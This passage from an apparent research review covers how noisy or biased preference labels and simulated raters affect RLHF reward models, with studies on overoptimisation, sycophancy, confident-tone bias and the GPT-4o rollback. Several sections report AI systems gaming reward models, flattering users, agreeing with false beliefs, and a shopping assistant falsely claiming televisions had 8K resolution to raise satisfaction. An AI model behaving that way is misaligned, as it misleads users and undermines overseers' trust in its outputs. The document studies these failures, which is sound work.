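2. The starting model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair.
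3. Thirteen simulated raters judged such pairs too. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older text-davinci-003, each with its own prompt.
4. The researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels. In practice, they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which match the original label half the time.
5. They trained reward models on the different sets of labels, optimised against them, and measured how often the results beat text-davinci-003's answers.

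Before any labels were flipped, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with that majority on 66%. Flipping a quarter of the simulated labels at random would lower the simulated raters' agreement to about 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues argue that the noisy raters are still no less faithful, because the noise favours neither answer.

They also measured inconsistency, as the share of judgements that differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

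| Source of labels | Inconsistency | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters with flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters without flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 rater | 0.10 | No |

As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with both the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, but kept rising with labels from the single GPT-4 rater. A developer using this rater would have concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With human labels and human judges, PPO had the higher win rate, at 55.1% compared with 50.7%.

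The flips mattered more than the variety of raters. Adding them to the single GPT-4 rater also seemed to produce overoptimisation, while using thirteen raters without flips did not.

This match with human data is weaker evidence than it looks. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. The raters with flips are also too inconsistent, by about as much as the raters without flips are too consistent. The simulation's ranking of training methods is a more independent check, and it closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for the methods that the researchers trained themselves.

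### Noisy labels trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues then asked whether simulated labels could train a model for real use. People compared the resulting models' answers with text-davinci-003's:

| Labels used for training with PPO | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| 13 simulated raters with flips | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

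The test had 805 instructions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between 43% and 44% could easily be due to chance, but the seven-point difference between the two kinds of simulated labels probably isn't.

Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The noisy raters are better for comparing training methods because they reveal when a method optimises too far, but the consistent rater produces a better model because its labels contain fewer mistakes for the model to exploit.

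The advice is sensible, but the experiment does not show that noise caused the difference. Human labels produced the best model even though people were far less consistent than GPT-4, so consistency alone cannot explain the result.

The simulated raters also differed in quality. Eight of the thirteen used ChatGPT or text-davinci-003, while the consistent rater used only GPT-4. The weaker models' judgements could account for some of the seven points. Isolating the effect of the noise would have required people to judge two models trained on the same GPT-4 labels, one with flips and one without. The researchers tried GPT-4 with flips, but scored the results with simulated judges.

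A preference for longer answers, shared by the labellers and judges, may also have inflated the results. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated raters did so 64% of the time. Answers grew during optimisation, from an average of 278 characters to 570 with best-of-16 sampling. Human judges even preferred the small model trained on human labels to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues think this is probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Some of the 55% may therefore reflect the shared preference for length, which random flips cannot create.

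### What later experiments found

The 43% result suggests that flipping a quarter of the labels can cancel the whole benefit of training. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found much less damage. They used a large reward model as the true standard of quality, flipped 5% to 50% of its labels, and trained a smaller model on them with DPO. Below a 30% error rate, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at a 45% error rate, the trained model beat the model it started from more than half the time.

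Uniform flips, errors concentrated on close calls and errors from an inaccurate reward model had similar effects. Gao, Alon and Metzler also used larger datasets than AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons, and they used the same reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. In AlpacaFarm, human judges evaluated the results, and their preferences differed somewhat from those of the simulated raters. The 25% flip rate alone therefore probably does not explain why AlpacaFarm's simulated labels failed to help.

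*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for the reward model itself. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%, about chance.

The most recent work concerns how the amount of data limits optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the greatest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

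√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If K is well above ln M, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Data raises this limit slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They then drew the labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The best achievable gain still followed the same curve, though a little less closely. They suggest that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out. If so, the harm from noise depends on how many labels a developer has, and AlpacaFarm's trade-off might be smaller with more than 10,000 labels.

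Consistent labels don't prevent overoptimisation either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton always labelled the answer their large reward model scored higher as the better one, and true quality still fell after enough optimisation. Smaller reward models and smaller datasets made the problem worse. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 rater may therefore only have delayed the decline beyond the range Dubois and colleagues tested. The same rater also judged the results, so any labelling mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

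Using noise to compare training methods has better support. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and compared ways of combining their scores. Averaging the scores worked well on clean labels but led to overoptimisation when they flipped 25% of the labels. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with both sets of labels.

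A developer who tested these methods on consistent simulated labels would have wrongly concluded that averaging was safe and underestimated the benefit of combining models, which was about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The methods that worked also weaken the trade-off, because they let a developer train on noisy labels with less risk that a model will exploit them.

These later experiments all used reward models or benchmarks to evaluate their results. None repeated the human comparison in which a model trained on ratings from AlpacaFarm's noisy raters was no better than its starting point.

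### How much noise is realistic

Flipping 25% of labels has become a convention. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses it "to more closely model real-world data distributions", and Coste and colleagues adopt it because human raters often disagree on about 25% or more of pairs.

Two raters who share the same preferences will disagree on 25% of pairs if each flips their answers at random only about 15% of the time. They disagree when exactly one of them flips, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε) if each has a flip rate of ε. A 25% flip rate would produce disagreement on 37.5% of pairs. The same calculation applies to one person who answers twice, so if annotators contradict themselves 25% of the time, as in the finding Xu and Jurgens cite, their flip rate is also about 15%. In AlpacaFarm, even a 17.5% flip rate was too low to produce overoptimisation.

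Coste and colleagues say that people typically agree 60–75% of the time, so a 25% flip rate is within the possible range. But that rate is right only if nearly all disagreement is error and errors are equally common on every kind of question.

Real errors are probably spread unevenly across prompts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uneven noise can distort a reward model even if it favours neither answer on any single question. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and 70% would prefer a neat layout to a messy one. The reward gaps are 1.39 for accuracy and 0.85 for layout, so an accurate but messy answer should score higher than a neat but inaccurate one. Now suppose raters flip 40% of their judgements about accuracy,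 which is hard to check, but only 5% of those about layout. The gaps become 0.24 and 0.75, and the neat but inaccurate answer scores higher. A simulator that flips all labels at the same rate would not show this reversal.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in five public datasets, using software that flags labels that are improbable under a statistical model. The estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. The highest is hard to accept as an error rate, because flipping 50% of labels at random would leave no information in them. The software cannot distinguish careless votes from considered minority votes, so the estimates may well include both.

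### Disagreement that is not noise

As in the two-worlds example, a 65% vote for A could come from raters who all waver, each choosing A 65% of the time, or from two groups with settled views. Asking each rater twice would show which. Wavering raters would repeat their answer 54.5% of the time, while raters with settled views would always repeat it.

Randomly flipping a consistent simulator's labels makes it inconsistent with itself, but doesn't reproduce disagreement between raters. AlpacaFarm's thirteen simulated raters did disagree with one another to some extent, but Dubois and colleagues found that this came mainly from using different language models, and the differences between GPT-4 and ChatGPT are a poor substitute for those between people.

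Raters sometimes disagree because they know different things. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also warn that experts may be outnumbered on difficult tasks. In that case, a developer who treats the minority as careless would discard the better-informed labels.

Developers have long used statistical methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is. The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label, so an annotator with an unusual but consistent view looks unreliable. Newer methods predict each annotator's labels separately. One of them, jury learning, lets a developer choose a mix of simulated annotators and count their votes. Demographics alone are often not enough to build such a jury, because they explain little of the disagreement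 on less socially charged tasks.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable individual annotators are. It used two datasets, each with four annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their labels. One was the dataset in which annotators later reviewed and withdrew some of their own labels. A classifier tried to identify which of the four had written an annotation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the classifier was right 57% of the time when given one annotation and 96% when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

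Averaging would not make pure noise more recognisable, so the annotators did have stable habits. But the classifier saw explanations as well as labels, and it could have recognised one annotator by their longer explanations, which would be little evidence of what that annotator preferred.

Chen and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each annotator. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting with up to 50 past examples, which gave limited and unstable results. The best method also showed the model another annotator's valid response to the same item and trained it to prefer the target annotator's. In the dataset with withdrawn labels, the researchers chose pairs in which both people had given the same label, so this step mainly taught the model how a person explains a label. Each dataset had only four annotators, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a large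 group.

### Can models predict where people disagree?

A developer usually has only one or two human labels for each pair of answers, so it would be useful if a model could predict how a larger group would split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would give a certain label.

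Reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Ordinary chat models usually predicted better when told to reason step by step first. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, usually did worse than chat models on the items that divided people most, and longer reasoning rarely helped them.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning-trained model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model gave more weight to annotators' different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage the first approach, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

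For chatbot preferences that strongly divided people, the average error in the predicted share was 27 points for chat models without reasoning, 20 points for chat models with reasoning, and 24 points for reasoning-trained models. All three did worse than predicting an even split every time, which would never be off by more than 17 points because the minority share on these items was always between a third and a half. Even the best prompted model was off by 18 points on average.

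Two much smaller models, fine-tuned on thousands of human labels, were off by only 9 and 11 points on the same items, but predicting an even split would also have done well. On a random sample of preference pairs, the small models' predictions of disagreement barely correlated with actual disagreement between people (0.003 and 0.020). The best large chat model's correlation was 0.23. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

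### What a consistent simulator erases

Suppose users ask an assistant how to back up a phone. Answer A gives two sentences for people who know the menus, and answer B lists every step. Experienced users, 65% of the total, always choose A, and beginners always choose B. A simulator that answers only as an experienced user would always choose A.

Its labels would look the same if 99% of people preferred A. A reward model trained on them could not distinguish a divided public from a nearly unanimous one, so the developer would have no sign that the assistant should ask users how much help they need.

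The simulator can also get the order of answers wrong. Answer C begins with A's two sentences and puts the full steps underneath. Experienced users narrowly prefer A, choosing C 45% of the time, but beginners choose C 95% of the time. Overall, C wins:

0.65 × 45% + 0.35 × 95% = 62.5%

A reward model trained on human labels would score C 0.51 higher than A. The consistent simulator would choose A every time, so the assistant would learn to leave out the steps beginners need.

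A reward model trained on human labels also loses information, because it gives each answer one score and so cannot show that beginners want B and experienced users want A. But the beginners' votes still affect the scores, which is why C can win. A developer who wants noisy labels can add random flips to consistent ones later, but this would not bring back the beginners' votes, because at any flip rate below 50% the simulator's labels would still favour A over C.

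## Systematic bias in preference labels

Unlike random label flips, systematic bias can make the worse answer win most comparisons, and collecting more labels then only reinforces the reward model's incorrect ranking.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds more confident, and a bias towards confidence leads 53% of raters to choose it. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the developer can be almost sure that raters prefer the confident answer, although it is no better.

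### One bias from label to output

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate what a bias of this size does in training. They suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. This is only a hypothesis, because most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and not from preference ranking. But their arithmetic applies to any bias:

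1. **Labels.** Raters normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a more measured one. Stress affects a fifth of the labels and makes the comforting answer 15 points more likely to win. Its overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%.
2. **Rewards.** With β = 1, the comforting answer's reward rises by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, relative to the other answer's.
3. **Outputs.** Ideal optimisation multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ = 0.1, the odds rise 3.3 times, so a model that gave the comforting answer half the time now gives it 77% of the time. If λ = 0.05, it does so 92% of the time.

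A large workforce does not necessarily dilute such a bias, since raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material may also share the bias. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. A simulated rater is an extreme case, because one model gives every label and its biases will not average out however many labels the developer collects.

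Some systematic errors do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that a consistent shift in raters' scores hardly affected a reward model's accuracy, whereas random labels reduced it. Presumably, a rater who scores every answer too generously still ranks them in the right order. A bias is more harmful when it favours a feature that only some answers have, because the reward model can learn to reward that feature.

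*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that a reward model became significantly biased towards a format even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data. Both best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation then exploited the bias, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

### When optimisation makes a model agree with errors

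In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation strengthens or weakens a bias. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and prove that light optimisation makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the false belief score higher on average than those that correct it.

Under heavy optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a few very high-scoring answers that agree with errors can be enough to increase agreement, even if correction scores higher on average. The effect also depends on the starting model, and is small if that model almost never agrees with errors. If it agrees with a share p of errors, the change in that share is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.01.

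Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They added user pressure, such as a tentative wrong guess, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

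As n grew, best-of-n sampling selected answers that agreed with the user more often for those questions and less often for the others. The same optimisation can therefore make a model more truthful on one question and less truthful on another, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher. The experiment does not show that human raters caused the bias, because Shapira and colleagues did not trace the scores back to individual labels.

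### Confident answers hide mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) provides direct evidence that raters judge confident writing too leniently. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in their normal tone, a cautious tone and an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

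| Tone | How far crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 points |
| Normal | 16.2 points |
| Authoritative | 22.3 points |

Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But length can't explain the whole pattern, because crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the normal ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that they knew what they were testing and were not strictly unbiased, but their expectations would have to be very strong to produce a difference this large.

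Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings correlated strongly with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did. Refusals are obvious, whereas a rater has to look up a claim to find out that it is wrong.

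Training on such ratings may make an assistant sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### The GPT-4o rollback

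In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

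The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment.

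The tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

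A faithful simulation of those users would also have approved the update. It would have correctly predicted that people would like the new model, but OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them.

The users were also rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this produces more sycophantic labels than independent rating, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, a developer could reduce the bias by having one simulated person write the message and another, who doesn't share the writer's beliefs, rate the replies.

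### Giving biased labels less weight

Horter and colleagues, whose method faces the charge of paternalism, use an LLM judge's estimate of the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias to set a separate β for each label:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the estimated chance of bias at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply β falls. In the main experiment, k = 30 and θ = 0.40. If the judge puts the chance of bias at 0.2, β is 0.998 and the label counts almost in full. If the judge puts it at 0.5, β is 0.047 and the reward model learns almost nothing from the label.

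Suppose three labels favour a biased answer, each with D = 0.5, and one favours the right answer, with D = 0.2. If the two rewards start equal, each label affects them in proportion to its β. The biased labels have a combined weight of 3 × 0.047 = 0.14, against 0.998 for the correct label. A reward model that fitted these four labels as closely as possible would give the right answer a reward about 2.5 higher. With β fixed at 1, it would give the biased answer a reward ln 3 (about 1.1) higher.

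The main experiment used a dataset of questions that provoke 29 kinds of cognitive bias. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a choice between a right answer and an answer that showed the bias. They then created labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four and trained reward models on them. They used the reward models to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Model | Right answers on new questions |
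|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned with a fixed β | about 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned with β adjusted for each label | 67.6% |

With a fixed β, optimisation turned a three-to-one majority for the biased answers into near-unanimity. Horter and colleagues got similar results with fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and with random values. As in the honey example, no single β could put the less popular answer ahead.

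#### What the judge has to recognise

The judge must assess the chosen answer as well as the question. In a smaller test, lowering β for questions that seemed likely to provoke a bias left accuracy at 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. This reduced the weight of both correct and biased choices, so the biased choices still outweighed the correct ones. Lowering β only where the chosen answer looked biased raised accuracy to 54.6%.

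The gains depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, so that they could reverse its estimates.

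Another result suggests that the judge supplied most of the useful information. When half of the labels favoured the right answer and half the biased one, the labels contained no information about which was right. The corrected model still reached 82.7% accuracy, close to the 82.2% of pairs in which the judge could pick out the biased answer. A developer with such a judge might do nearly as well by ignoring the raters and training on the judge's choices. Accuracy did fall to 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one, so the raters' labels still had an effect when they were mostly wrong.

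Real preference data would be a harder test. In the experiment, the biased labels did not come from people, every question had a right answer, and every wrong answer showed a well-known bias. When a rater prefers a longer answer, as in the two-worlds example, the judge might mistake a real preference for a bias, and the method would then suppress that preference.

### Biases that a corrector adds

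A judge that corrects human labels has its own biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' preferences differ from people's on five features of an answer: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so each pair differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They then compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and LLM judges.

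The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a given feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Those two models are now old, but a developer who had used these judges to correct people's weakness for flattery would have produced labels that favored flattery more.

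The reward models' strong preference for lists is mostly harmless because people share it. In the models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the test, the models chose the list 89.5% of the time. People also strongly preferred lists in the test, where the answers differed in little else, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

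#### Corrections that go too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o add that bias to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models to associate the bias with worse answers.

After the correction, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large drops on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The models had originally favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so the correction moved them further from human preferences on both.

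When developers keep correcting reward models for a preference for length, the models can end up biased against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leading model on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Each school maths problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution nearly three times as long. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

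Fein and colleagues found other biases too:

- **Confidence.** Starting a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. They also preferred a wrong answer without this admission to the same wrong answer with it.
- **Agreement.** When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the reward models favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
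- **Style.** Scores depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some combinations of reward model and writing style it was between 0.2 and 0.4.

The first two resemble human biases. The third looks more like a simulator artefact, because ordinary readers have no obvious reason to prefer text that Qwen would write to text that Llama would write.

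Some of these biases were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations for long and short versions of the same answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed it before the model computed a score. This method reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, and in some models the bias about the order of the options, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed close to its original 70.1%. The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with users. When it lowered the scores for agreeing with users who were wrong, it also lowered the scores for agreeing with users who were right, or made the reward models worse in other ways.

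### Giving raters better information

A developer can also leave the judgement to the rater but change what the rater knows. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which shows raters the likely consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it.

A rater usually has to guess whether advice will turn out well, so the assistant can improve its rating by making the rater too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, the user makes a decision based on the advice, and a language model then simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can contain errors without giving the assistant a reason to lie, because nothing the assistant says can influence them. The assistant might still learn from the errors in other ways. For example, if the simulated world always made expensive products work well, the assistant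 would learn to recommend them.

In the main experiment, a shopping assistant can see the features of three products, but a simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, can't see all of them. The customer questions the assistant, decides what to buy, and compares the service with that of another assistant. In one condition the customer makes this comparison immediately, and in the other after learning whether the product met their requirements.

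As the assistant trained on the immediate judgements, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the assistant said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it trained on judgements made with hindsight, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the assistant told the customer that none of the televisions met the requirement.

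Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test assistants trained in each way. Real value here is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the buyer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
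| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People gave nearly the same immediate ratings to the assistant that misled them as to the one that helped them. A simulated rater that matched those ratings perfectly would also have scored the two assistants nearly the same.

People tested only the finished assistants, so the study doesn't show whether hindsight would improve human training labels as much as it improved simulated ones. The task also suits the method, because each customer had a clear requirement and the outcome depended on a fact about the product. Liang and colleagues expect that longer and more complicated chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

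### Copying, discounting or informing

The three approaches rest on different assumptions about where the error comes from and who can recognise it.

| Approach | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the biased judgement | The developer wants a forecast, or will separate the bias from the preference later | The reward model learns the bias, and optimisation amplifies it |
| Give the judgement less weight | A judge can tell which choices are mistakes | The judge misses some errors, treats some tastes as errors and adds its own biases |
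| Give the rater better information | The error comes from missing information, and the developer can supply it accurately | The rater remains biased despite knowing the facts, or the information is misleading |

In the honey example, copying the raters puts the dangerous answer ahead by 0.62. A judge that can identify the botulism risk could instead give very little weight to their votes for that answer. But if the judge is also biased against long answers, it may give just as little weight to votes for a safe answer that is long.

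Informing the raters would preserve their preference for fuller answers, but hindsight simulation would be a poor way to inform them here. Infant botulism is rare, so nearly every simulated baby who ate honey would be fine, and raters might trust the dangerous answer even more. Telling them directly that honey can cause botulism in babies would be better. A simulated rater that knew this and otherwise behaved as people do would reject the dangerous answer and still prefer the fuller of two safe ones.

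Better information does less to correct flattery, because people like the student who enjoys praise for a weak essay may already suspect the truth.

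## Simulated users as training partners for assistants

The simulated customer in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment both questioned the assistant and rated its service. A developer can instead use two models, a realistic one to question the assistant and a better-informed one to rate it.

A simulated user who writes messages supplies the situation the assistant responds to. In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines the learner's next input after each action. In a conversation with an assistant, the user is the part of the environment that writes the next message. A simulated user draws that message from a probability distribution P(next message | h, a), where h is the conversation so far and a is the assistant's reply. Training tries to raise a score, called the reward, which can come from the simulated user or from someone else.

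Suppose a parent asks whether they can stir honey into porridge. A real parent might not mention that the porridge is for an eight-month-old, and might believe a confident wrong answer.

| Simulated parent | The parent's own rating is the reward | A judge who knows the baby's age and the botulism risk gives the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: leaves out the age and believes a confident answer | The assistant learns to reassure | The assistant learns to ask who the porridge is for |
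| Corrected: gives the age and knows about botulism | The assistant learns to warn parents who mention a baby | The assistant learns to warn parents who mention a baby |

An assistant trained with the corrected parent never has to ask about age, so it doesn't learn to. The faithful parent makes asking necessary, but would give the wrong answer a good rating. In this example, the best training uses the faithful parent for the conversation and a corrected score for the assistant's answer.

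### The same assistant with different partners

Suh and colleagues tested whether more realistic simulated users produce better assistants. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player followed a prompt that described a user with a goal, and it wrote every message itself.
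- The role-player with real openings took its first message from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and wrote the rest.
- The role-player with personas also started from a real message, but received a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- The fine-tuned simulator started from a real message too, but had trained on what people wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

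Each simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, which the assistant had to work out from the user's messages. After up to five exchanges, two LLM judges that could see the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant met the goal, how useful its replies were and how clear they were. The average score was the reward. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

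The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. Each person worked on it with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
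| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the basic role-player thus made no difference that people could reliably notice, even though the role-player's prompt told it to be vague, misspell words, give wrong information and sometimes overlook the assistant's mistakes. Telling a model to make human errors was evidently a poor substitute for training it on what people write.

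The human study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the later messages, because the fine-tuned simulator also started with real opening messages and the basic role-player didn't. The study also covered only writing, where the benefit may be unusually large.

The judges knew the user's goal and did not have to share the user's impatience or ignorance, so the experiment combined realistic user behaviour with a score partly corrected for the user's errors. The correction was partial because the judges had no verified facts to check the answers against. Since every assistant had the same judges, the 58% is evidence for training in realistic situations, but it is not evidence about whether a reward model should copy human mistakes.

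### Results beyond the human study

Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. Each request has a checklist of about eleven requirements, and three LLM judges not used in training assessed which requirements a reply met.

| Training partner | Checklist items met | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 51.1% | |
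| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| No simulated user, only real conversation histories | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real opening messages helped, and realistic later messages helped further. The gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. It was not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

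The last row weakens the case for building a simulated user. For this assistant, the researchers took histories from real conversations, had the model write one reply to each, and scored the reply. This worked about as well as training with the fine-tuned simulator, though WildBench favours the method because it also tests single replies to real histories. In simulated conversations of several turns, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, but by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, and human raters did not compare the two assistants. The fine-tuned simulator also needs a large collection of real conversations, so a developer who can build one could use the simpler method instead.

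#### Larger simulators

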